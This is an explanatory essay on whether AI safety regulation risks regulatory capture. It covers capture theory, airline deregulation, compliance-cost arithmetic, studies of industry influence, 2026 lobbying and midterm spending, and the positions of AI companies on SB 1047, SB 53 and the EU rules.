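He explained this by comparing it to laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they closed their legal competitors for a day. The bootleggers didn't have to defend their interest in public, because the Baptists had given politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws.

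Regulators also had their own reasons to like such a law. Yandle thought they tried to minimize their mistakes and the expense of enforcing complicated rules. One simple rule for everyone leaves fewer decisions to get wrong and looks fair, but it can also burden small companies most.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private governance of AI to new safety laws, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists who supported bans on alcohol sales, and the leading developers to the bootleggers who profited from them. It accepts that many advocates are sincere and that developers may share their concerns. A sincere campaign for safety can produce a law that burdens small companies most, without anyone conspiring.

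In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his theory "perhaps novel but crude". It explains how a bad law can get enough support to pass, but not whether the Baptists were right about alcohol. The same kind of coalition could form behind a good law or against AI regulation. People who sincerely care about open-source software or economic growth may campaign against rules alongside investors who would make more money without them.

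### The airlines and their regulator

U.S. airline regulation fits Stigler's theory better than most cases. A 1938 law let federal regulators, soon organized as the Civil Aeronautics Board, decide which airlines could fly between states and what they could charge. The 16 airlines that already had routes in 1938 kept them, and the board refused nearly a hundred petitions for new service before the mid-1970s.

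In *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, Jordan (1975) found considerable evidence that the Civil Aeronautics Board had protected established airlines from new competitors and let them charge as much as 50 to 100 percent more than they could have without it. Airlines that stayed within one state largely escaped these rules. The success of two of them, Pacific Southwest Airlines in California and Southwest in Texas, helped persuade Congress to deregulate the industry in 1978.

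The airlines didn't keep all the extra money. The free-market group FEE argues that non-price competition and the board's limits on profits passed much of the benefit to airline workers and aircraft manufacturers. Even so, Yandle reported in 1983 that some airline executives missed the regulated prices.

Captured regulation can end, but it may take decades. In 1971, Peltzman worked on a plan to deregulate trucking and railroads as a staff member for President Nixon's economic advisers. Truckers and their union lobbied hard against it, and Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, got the plan dropped. As president in 1975, Ford made the same reform a top priority, and all of it became law within five years. Inflation and railroad bankruptcies had made the old system too expensive.

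The CAB case has limited relevance to AI safety. The board's main powers were over routes and fares, while a separate agency handled most air safety. Congress abolished the board and kept the safety regulator, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). So the case is good evidence against letting a regulator choose which companies may compete, a power that a licensing system for AI developers could easily create. It is much weaker evidence against rules on testing or accident reports.

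Unlike the CAB, which had been too hard on newcomers, the FAA was too easy on an established airline. A Department of Transportation report found that FAA managers had let Southwest fly 46 planes in 2006 and 2007 that were overdue for safety inspections, and had ignored inspectors who raised concerns.

### Too strict or too weak?

Industry influence can make rules too strict or too weak. Wei, Ezell and colleagues count both as capture in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Public debate about AI usually concerns rules so strict that only incumbents can follow them, but most of the 17 policy experts interviewed for the paper worried more about rules that were too weak, or about having none.

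An incumbent can weaken a law by getting itself exempted, or by getting a compute threshold raised so that fewer of its models count as advanced. It can also persuade legislators to move duties from the developer of a general-purpose model to the businesses that adapt the model for hospitals, banks or schools. This can leave everyone less safe, even though it may look like a sensible focus on how people use AI.

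*The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how safety rules could come to serve incumbents. In the model, a regulator sets a minimum safety standard, a developer decides how much to invest in safety and performance, and a specialist company then adapts the product. If a weak standard applies only to the specialist, the developer can invest less in safety and leave the specialist to make up the difference, which can lower overall safety.

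Regulatory capture can make rules too strict or too weak, and the two problems need opposite remedies. Repealing a rule may let new companies in if the rule was blocking them, but if incumbents had already weakened the rule, repeal removes whatever protection was left. A single law can also have both problems, for instance by requiring expensive paperwork from every developer but very little actual safety.

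Accusations of capture can also serve private interests. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses its title for cases in which an industry complains about capture to avoid regulation. Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some companies and investors who make the accusation. Their financial interest is a reason to ask them for the same evidence as anyone else, though it doesn't make them wrong.

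### How companies influence policymakers

AIAL's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* identifies 27 patterns of corporate capture, most of which fall under a few channels. The most visible channel is lobbying, where companies meet legislators, comment on drafts and suggest amendments. Much of this lobbying is useful, because a legislator who has never trained a model may not know that a requirement is impossible to meet. Wei and colleagues therefore don't treat all industry influence as capture.

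Agenda-setting happens earlier, when politicians decide which problems deserve attention. A company doesn't have to defeat a proposal on market power if legislators are busy with biological weapons, or the other way round. Advocates also set agendas. R Street argues that safety groups gain influence through repeated contact with lawmakers, who often know little about a new technology and come to see it the way the groups do.

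A company can also control what a regulator learns. It can leave out an unfavorable test result, or send so many documents that a small office can't read them all. Such cases are hard to judge from outside. For example, Anthropic's stated reason for removing evidence from METR's review is plausible whether or not the company also had something to hide.

An official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to upset it, and one who comes from a developer may bring old loyalties along with technical knowledge. But a government that hired nobody from the industry would have to rely on the companies to explain their own systems. Winter and Bullock's proposed reserve of industry specialists would give the government more expertise but also make divided loyalties more likely.

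Capture can happen without anyone offering a favor. Regulators and developers may have studied at the same universities and have the same friends, and a regulator may come to share the industry's view of what is reasonable. Social scientists call this cultural capture. It is hard to detect because the regulator sincerely believes in the decision. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* also notes that the process by which companies shape rules "need not be a corrupt one".

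Companies can also influence the people policymakers trust. A university researcher who depends on a developer for money or access to its models may avoid questions that would embarrass it. A think tank funded by technology investors has a similar conflict of interest if it writes about the cost of regulation. The FRONTIER Act would have the largest developers hire the independent organizations that judge their safeguards, and an evaluator that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient.

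### What a fixed cost does to competition

A law can also favor incumbents without any of this influence, because some compliance costs are the same for every company. Suppose following a safety law costs $10 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual sales, and 20 percent for one with $50 million. The smaller company may have to close or sell itself.

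Useful rules can also serve incumbents. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) reports one of Peltzman's examples, the requirement to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large companies can afford far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was meant to make banks safer, but its costs led many smaller banks to leave the business.

An incumbent may therefore profit by supporting a law that costs it money, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. If the law drives out small competitors, and the $10 billion company can then raise its prices by 0.2 percent without losing sales, it gains $20 million, twice the $10 million the law costs it. A 0.1 percent increase would be enough to break even. Lancieri and colleagues give Hewlett Packard, which pushed for stricter environmental controls, as a real example.

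Legislators can prevent much of this by exempting smaller companies. The table shows the effect of exempting companies with revenue below $500 million.

| Yearly revenue | Cost without exemption | Share of revenue | Cost with exemption | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $10 million | 20% | $0 | 0% |
| $499 million | $10 million | 2.0% | $0 | 0% |
| $500 million | $10 million | 2% | $10 million | 2% |
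| $1 billion | $10 million | 1% | $10 million | 1% |
| $10 billion | $10 million | 0.1% | $10 million | 0.1% |

The exemption spares small companies the burden and also removes the incumbent's motive for supporting the rule. The $10 billion company still pays to comply, but its small competitors stay in business, so it has no reason to expect higher prices in return.

The exemption also creates a sudden jump in cost at $500 million. Suppose a company keeps 20 percent of its revenue as profit before compliance costs. At $499 million in revenue, it earns $99.8 million. At $500 million, it owes the full $10 million and earns only $90 million, and its revenue must reach $549 million to restore its earlier profit. With a 10 percent margin, it would have to reach $599 million. A company near the threshold might therefore put off growing, or sell itself to an incumbent that already pays for compliance,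 in which case the exemption would have strengthened the incumbent.

For frontier developers, though, revenue can be a misleading measure. A new company has to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to train a leading model. If it spends $300 million, a $10 million compliance bill adds about 3 percent, which is unlikely to keep it out of the market. The 20 percent burden is a much better argument against broad rules that also apply to small companies using someone else's model. A revenue exemption also creates a safety risk, because a company with almost no sales but a lot of investors' money could train a dangerous model and have no obligations under the law.

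### Are AI safety rules especially exposed?

Thomas Metcalf thinks AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture. In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), he defines capture as powerful organizations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. He worries about the technical complexity of AI, the high stakes and the concentration of power in a few large companies. He thinks captured safety rules could entrench those companies and shut out smaller developers. Dickinson, who draws on Metcalf to argue against AI legislation, emphasizes rapid innovation, companies' superior information and their concentrated resources.

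The argument about information is strong. Drug companies also know more about their products than regulators do, but drug regulators can rely on established methods for clinical trials. AI regulators have much weaker tests and often need the developer's help to interpret the results. However, a developer is at least as likely to use this advantage to persuade regulators that a dangerous model is safe as to persuade them to burden its rivals. The companies' advantage in information is also a reason for disclosure, which reduces it.

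When an industry is concentrated in a few rich companies, they can organize easily, as Stigler's theory requires, but in AI some of their opponents are organized too. The newer companies that fought SB 1047 were, unlike scattered customers with $2 at stake. R Street reports that five or six companies have traded the lead at the frontier, with about ten more close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by around 80 percent since 2023. It argues that this competition gives incumbents a reason to seek protection. That may be so, but competitors that can match the leaders' models can probably afford the same paperwork. R Street argues more convincingly that people who haven't yet started a company can't lobby for it.

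Rapid innovation makes officials depend on industry advice, since they have to keep relearning the subject. But it also makes it harder for an incumbent to know which rule to ask for. If a company gets a law written around its current way of building models, that law may burden the company itself three years later as its methods change.

Metcalf also notes that AI regulation has broad public support, from 62 to 79 percent in surveys. This gives companies that would profit from regulation (the "bootleggers") many sincere allies (the "Baptists"). But the public may also notice if a popular bill ends up favoring large companies. Attention usually fades after a bill passes, and few voters will read a technical standard that an agency issues two years later. Capture is therefore probably more likely while officials are working out the details of the rules, which agrees with Peltzman's view of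 when industry has most influence.

Metcalf is right to urge caution, particularly about licensing and other rules that need constant expert judgment. But his argument gives more reason to expect weak rules than strict ones, and it doesn't show that leaving AI to the market would avoid the problem. R Street would prefer competing private organizations to set the rules, and it offers credit-rating agencies as one model. Companies can capture private organizations too, if they get to choose which one judges them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that issued mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to securities that later failed.

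### What would show capture?

A rule that benefits a company may still be justified. Suppose one developer tests its models carefully and loses customers to a rival that doesn't. A testing requirement would help the careful developer, and it might also protect the public. Platformer made a similar point in 2023, arguing that not every safety rule was regulatory capture and that even challengers to the big companies were asking for government action.

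The model by Laufer and colleagues shows how a rule could help both companies and the public. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), an earlier version of their paper, explains that suitable standards for both a developer and the specialist that adapts its product work as a commitment, which lets both companies invest more in safety and still end up better off than without regulation. But the result doesn't show what happens to a newcomer that wants to compete with the developer.

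Wei and colleagues define capture in two parts, so a critic needs evidence that a policy goes against the public interest and that industry influence caused it. The first part would be easiest to show if a provision helped an incumbent but did nothing for safety. For example, a law might impose the full cost of compliance on small companies whose models pose little risk, or exempt models that the largest developers had already released. A critic could also point to an alternative that would have protected the public equally well and cost new companies less. This is sometimes hard to establish, because people disagree about what AI regulation is for. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals.

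Evidence of influence might include text that legislators copied from a company's draft into the bill, or a compute threshold that legislators raised to just above the level of a company's largest model after meeting its lobbyists. The case for influence would be much weaker if independent experts had recommended the same provision earlier, for reasons that still hold. A meeting alone proves little, since legislators also meet companies whose advice they ignore.

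Some evidence appears only after a law has been in force for some time. If fewer companies enter the market, prices rise, and accidents are as common as before, the law probably serves incumbents, though a critic still has to show that incumbents influenced it. If accidents become rarer, the critic would have to show that another rule could have achieved this with less damage to competition.

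## What does research show about industry influence and the cost of rules?

A company that wants to capture a regulator is unlikely to say so in writing, so researchers have had to ask people who follow policymaking closely. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about the influence of AI companies on US policy. They found them through government and civil society employers, published lists of AI specialists, web searches and referrals. Two of the experts were current or former congressional staffers, five came from universities and research organizations, six from American think tanks, advocacy groups and funders, and four from Europe. Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

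They showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI.

| Channel | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Academic capture | 10 |
| Information management, such as withholding data | 9 |
| Media capture | 7 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

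As examples of agenda-setting, the experts described companies telling policymakers that regulation would make America lose its race with China, or holding workshops on which AI risks deserved attention. Companies also published their own safety practices, which became the starting point for discussions of the law. A former congressional staffer said that companies liked to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics.

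Most of the experts feared weak rules more than excessive ones, and only three discussed companies using rules against their competitors. Two of those three doubted it was happening. One thought AI developers had not yet sold enough to have a market worth protecting, but that reason is out of date now that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public. The other said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, an argument that applies only to frontier developers.

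Most of the experts also did not think US policy was already captured, although many worried about how much influence the industry had. Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture can be premature while the debate continues.

These are the opinions of a small group, and people who study AI regulation professionally may be more inclined than a startup founder to see weak regulation as the danger. The list of channels made the answers easier to compare, but it may have reminded experts of some they would not have thought of themselves. Only four experts considered donations important, but the interviews are nearly three years old and took place before AI companies and their investors had spent tens of millions of dollars on an election.

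### Counting capture in the news

In 2026, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin tried to measure regulatory capture by searching 100 news articles for its 27 patterns of capture. Its researchers drew 25 articles at random from a collection they had built over ten months of weekly meetings. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act.

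Two researchers read each article separately and labeled the patterns of regulatory capture they saw. They chose exactly the same patterns for 21 articles, some of the same patterns for another 44, and no patterns in common for the remaining 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label that one of them still thought lacked evidence. This left 249 instances, with only 11 articles showing none.

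Discussion is a reasonable way to catch mistakes, but if two trained readers using the same definitions disagree completely on a third of the articles, another pair might have reached a noticeably different total.

The choice of articles affected the results even more. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the researchers' own collection and 3 percent of the Reuters reports. The revolving door between government and industry appeared in 24 and 5 percent, respectively. We can't estimate how common lobbying is from either sample, because reporters write about conflicts and scandals, and a quiet meeting that changes one clause of a bill may go unreported.

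Many of the 249 instances also don't meet Wei and colleagues' definition of capture, which requires a policy against the public interest. One of AIAL's largest categories covers companies that ignore existing copyright, privacy, antitrust or labor law, or interpret it in a self-serving way. A company that breaks copyright law may be doing serious harm, but it hasn't changed the law. AIAL acknowledges that its study does not measure the extent of capture or connect the patterns to what regulators did. It still urges policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but these counts don't provide enough support for that conclusion.

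The study is more useful as a record of the arguments that accompany industry influence. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the 100 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15. Both favor less regulation, which is consistent with what the interviewed experts feared. However, the articles may miss companies that want strict rules for their rivals, since such companies would be unlikely to say so to a Reuters journalist.

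### What companies write to federal agencies

Before a federal agency makes a rule, it usually has to publish a proposal and consider the public's comments. Legal scholars worry about "information capture", in which companies gain an advantage by submitting more technical material than anyone else can produce or check. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. The study used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared kinds of commenter after adjusting for comment length.

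Universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many sources as companies did in comments of the same length, which is the opposite of what the theory would predict. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the companies' rate. Companies mostly cited websites.

Trade associations cited laws and legal cases at more than three times the rate of the companies they often represent, and government documents at more than twice the rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that the two divide the work, with the associations making the legal arguments. Someone who read only the comments signed by individual companies would therefore underestimate how well prepared the industry is.

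Companies were also no more likely than others to cite themselves. Of the 779 organizations, 38 accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations. These were 13 civil society groups, 10 companies, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. When companies cited their own research, 64 percent of it had not been peer-reviewed, compared with 38 percent for universities, though the company figure comes from only 117 citations.

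This is good evidence that companies do not dominate the written record with references. It is weaker evidence about information capture, partly because Tran and colleagues removed reports and other documents that commenters had attached. A 300-page attachment would be an obvious way for a company to overwhelm a small agency. A short comment from a leading developer may also carry weight without citations, because the agency knows that the developer has seen models the agency hasn't.

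Tran and colleagues also could not test whether the comments changed anything, since many of the proposals never led to a rule. They cite an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. But other research they cite found that businesses had more influence on final rules than other commenters did. They also note that AI companies can reach policymakers through lobbying, congressional testimony and the media, where other groups are at a much greater disadvantage than in the comment process.

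### Influence through research and safety arguments

Academic capture is harder to count because a researcher with industry ties may be completely honest. In 2024, seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a proposal for how governments should use evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that five of the seventeen had ties to for-profit companies, which the proposal did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and Together.ai.

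A legislator deciding how much evidence to demand before regulating would want to know that some of the people giving advice might be subject to the regulation, although the missing disclosure doesn't make the paper's advice wrong. Researchers who recommend strict rules should also disclose whether they have worked for, or taken money from, a developer that supports those rules.

Tran and colleagues credit Yew and Judge (2025) with showing that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favor AI companies. Officials who come to believe that safety is mainly a matter of running the right tests might let developers write the standard, because developers know the most about the tests. The resulting rules would be unenforceable, whereas critics who worry about capture usually expect safety arguments to produce rules that are too strict.

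A recent agreement at least resembles what Yew and Judge describe. On September 29, 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta promised at the White House to regulate themselves through internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). It would be a clear case if the companies had used it to prevent a binding rule that the administration was about to make. But the White House had already asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard in March, so the companies may not have needed to do much to persuade it.

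### Lobbying

Companies that lobby the federal government must report their spending every quarter. The table shows the figures for July to September 2026. Meta's figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Apple's comes from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Verge.

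| Company | Federal lobbying, July to September 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million | Gold |
| Apple | $3.1 million | UA.News |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | Infobae |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | Infobae |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | Infobae |

The last three figures add up to $5.79 million. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, gave a total of $7.5 million for the same companies, and Infobae attributes the difference to accounting. Nvidia reports its spending under a definition from the tax code, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the lobbying law's definition, so the figures in the table are not exactly comparable.

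The frontier developers started out spending very little on lobbying. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, both records at the time (Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026)). Together they spent $3.17 million in the second quarter, $1.97 million of it by Anthropic (The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026)). Over nine months this comes to about $5.7 million for Anthropic and $3.7 million for OpenAI. Meta spent more than either total in a single quarter, but its spending has barely grown from $5.8 million in the same quarter of 2025 (Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025)).

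The industry as a whole spends far more. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Wei and colleagues cite findings that industry had hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023, and that 77 percent of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials registered that year were with the industry.

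Companies must name the subjects they lobbied on, but these totals don't show how much a company spent on safety rules or which side it took. In its latest filing, Anthropic listed children's online safety, chip exports, the electricity costs of data centers and an executive order that renames AI "superintelligence". OpenAI's topics included copyright, cybersecurity tests and antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation and no accountability. The lobbying totals can't support that claim, and the money spent on the 2026 elections contradicts it.

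### The 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums, fought over AI regulation in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with money from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It favors light federal regulation that would override state laws. Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future and received $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

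*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that none of it went to elections. The condition limits how Anthropic's own money can be used, but the gift can still help campaigns indirectly, because paying for an ally's other work can free up other donors' money for elections.

The figures in the next table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published shortly after the election.

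| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The side that wanted stricter rules therefore spent more. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, which relays a CNBC count of federal filings up to October 20, also reports that groups for stricter safeguards had spent more, about $39 million compared with about $34 million for Leading the Future. Both sides put most of their money into primaries, where fewer people vote and an unknown candidate can gain more from advertising. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races.

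Bores, a New York state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, lost his Democratic primary with 35 percent of the vote to the winner's 39, even though his AI-funded supporters outspent his AI-funded opponents by nearly two to one. He might have lost without the attack ads, so his defeat doesn't show that they worked. The race was expensive for both sides, and Leading the Future's involvement mobilized safety advocates. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested.

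Leading the Future's higher success rate is also poor evidence of influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Nor did winning candidates always do what their supporters wanted. The group spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI regulation. Representative Ben McAdams of Utah, who also received major support from the group, has called for federal guardrails.

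Stigler's theory assumes that voters have too little at stake to pay attention, which was not true of AI in 2026. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. A politician who accepts help from the industry now has to worry that voters will notice any favors given in return.

Still, equal spending may not produce equal influence. A federal law has to pass both houses of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a veto. A group that opposes regulation only has to block a bill at one of these stages, so it could lose many elections and still get the outcome it prefers. This advantage doesn't show up in the spending totals, and it is another reason to take the experts' fear of weak rules seriously.

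People who apply the word "capture" to only one of these networks are inconsistent. Amodei and Brockman each run a frontier developer that would be subject to the laws Congress is considering. If candidates backed by Public First help write a law that burdens Anthropic's rivals and does little for safety, Public First's spending will be evidence of capture too.

### The GDPR and the missing apps

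The interviews and spending figures are about influence. They don't show whether safety rules would drive out small companies, and AI laws are too new for researchers to measure this. The closest available comparison is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018 and applies to both small app developers and the largest technology companies.

The preprint *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* reported that about a third of the apps on Google's Play Store disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and concluded that the law was the cause. If that is right, a law meant to restrain companies like Google badly hurt the smallest developers.

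*The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022) disputes this explanation. Google had begun removing outdated apps and tightening its review process in 2017, so Google itself may have deleted many of the missing apps. Apple's App Store had no similar drop, although the GDPR applied to apps there too. The EU also accounted for less than 20 percent of app revenues. A developer that found the law too expensive to follow could therefore have withdrawn its app only from the EU and kept most of its income.

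Despite these objections, the GDPR may have caused some of the exits. Apps on the two stores may have differed in ways that made Apple's developers better prepared for the law, for instance. The critics themselves conclude that nobody can separate the law's effect from that of Google's cleanup without data that only Google has, so the one-third figure is not a reliable estimate of how many exits the law caused. Anyone who uses it to predict the effects of an AI law should at least mention the dispute.

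Even if the GDPR had caused every one of those exits, the result would not transfer directly to SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The GDPR covers even a student whose game collects players' email addresses, but the two AI laws apply to the developer that trained a frontier model, not to a student who builds a tutoring app on it. The GDPR is a better comparison for the parts of the EU AI Act that regulate particular uses of AI, because those can reach small companies.

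A law that exempts small companies could still affect them. A frontier developer might raise its prices to cover compliance, or delay a model in a state with strict rules. Either would hurt the maker of the tutoring app, much as makers of medical implants were hurt when their suppliers feared liability. Google's cleanup suggests another risk, which is that a powerful company can impose its own requirements at the same time as a law. If a cloud provider began to demand safety documents from every AI developer it served, small developers would face a burden that the legislature had deliberately spared them.

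### What do the AI laws cost?

There seems to be no public estimate of what it costs a developer to comply with SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU's rules for general-purpose models. This is a serious gap because the argument about competition is largely about costs. Without an estimate, people who call these laws cheap or ruinous are guessing.

A good estimate of a law's cost would count only what the law adds. Several frontier developers had safety frameworks before any American law required one. For them, SB 53 adds incident reports, legal review and the risk of a fine for breaking their own commitments, but most of the work on the framework is already done. A newcomer without a framework would have to pay for all of it, so the same legal duty can cost the newcomer more.

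The former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues described how an incumbent might take advantage of this. A large company can ask the government to turns its existing practices into law, so that its competitors have to adopt them while it avoids spending more on compliance. This would be a much milder form of capture than a licensing system, and it might not be against the public interest if the practices are good.

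Delaying a model's release could cost a developer more than the paperwork a rule requires. Suppose an outside audit costs $2 million and delays by one month the release of a model that would have earned $100 million a month. If those sales are never recovered, the delay costs the developer fifty times as much as the audit, and an estimate that counted only auditors' fees and compliance staff would miss most of the total. A newcomer that has borrowed money to train its first model might find the same delay harder to survive than an incumbent with other products to sell. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not make developers wait for an outside body's approval, so the cost of delay is mainly a reason for caution about heavier rules.

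## Do the AI companies that ask for regulation stand to gain from it?

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke the licence of a developer that broke its safety rules. ChatGPT was then less than six months old and OpenAI led the field, so people soon suspected Altman of asking for protection from newcomers.

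### Altman's licence

The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz backs many AI start-ups, made the accusation in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He used Yandle's theory to cast AI executives as bootleggers who wanted the government to protect them from start-ups and open-source software. In October, Andrew Ng said that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction to get laws against open-source models, which they didn't want to compete with. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. Hassabis disagreed and said people had to discuss the risks of much more capable systems before those systems existed.

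Altman had already answered part of this concern when he told the senators that he didn't want to slow down small companies or open-source projects. A few days later, OpenAI wrote that models below a high level of capability should need neither licences nor audits. That exemption would protect a start-up that builds a product on someone else's model, but not a company trying to train a better model than OpenAI's, which is the kind of competitor OpenAI had most reason to fear.

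OpenAI later stopped asking for a licence, however. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. The capture theory explains his 2023 testimony reasonably well, but it has difficulty explaining the change over the next two years. He may have changed his mind about the danger, or a licence may have become less attractive once several rivals had caught up and would also have qualified.

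### What the companies did when there was a bill

A company that wants strict rules, whether for good or bad reasons, should support them when a legislature proposes them. The table shows the public positions of four large developers and one investor on the two California bills and on the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The EU column refers mainly to the code of practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show how they will comply.

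| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public support; later said it could "live with it" | Lobbied for lighter duties, then signed the code |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Supported | Signed the code |
| Meta | Opposed | No public support before passage | Refused to sign the code |
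| Google | Opposed | No public support before passage | Signed the code, with reservations |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Campaigned against it | Criticized it for regulating how developers build models | Had no code to sign, but invested in Mistral, which lobbied for lighter rules |

The table's information on SB 53 comes from The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, which cites Bloomberg's observation that Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support the bill.

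Google and Meta both opposed SB 1047, even though they could have paid for compliance more easily than almost anyone. This suggests that safety laws don't reliably protect incumbents. OpenAI had asked for a licensing requirement, then opposed the bill, which didn't include one, arguing that the federal government should handle the matter. Signing the EU code is weaker evidence that a developer wants regulation than supporting a bill is, because the EU's rules apply whether or not the developer signs.

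That leaves Anthropic as the company the accusation could most plausibly fit. It announced its support for SB 53 late in the legislative process, in September 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that the company preferred federal rules to "a patchwork of state regulations" but was unwilling to wait for Washington. Three months earlier, Amodei had opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, he wanted a national transparency standard instead. He pointed out that Anthropic already published the information such a standard would require and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies, but he thought companies might lose their reasons to be open as models became more powerful.

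This is a sensible argument for a law, but a company that wants the law to copy its own practices would probably make it too.

### Sacks's charge

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). He also called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

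The attack was a reply to a post by Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder. According to The Decoder, Clark called it "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration on many subjects. He argued that simple rules with thresholds that protected start-ups could help the whole industry. Food, medicine and aircraft all carry labels, he said, and AI products should too. He also feared that without modest rules now, governments would later impose much harsher ones, as he thought they had done to nuclear power.

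To support his charge, Sacks needs evidence that SB 53 burdens start-ups, but the law puts its main duties on large frontier developers. Anthropic also didn't start the campaign in California, since Wiener had introduced SB 1047 before Anthropic offered even qualified support for it. Sacks had a better case for saying that Anthropic exaggerated. In May 2025 he had accepted that mass unemployment and uncontrollable AI were legitimate worries but accused Amodei of choosing the most sensational version of each, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). That may be a fair criticism of a particular forecast, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would profit from the law.

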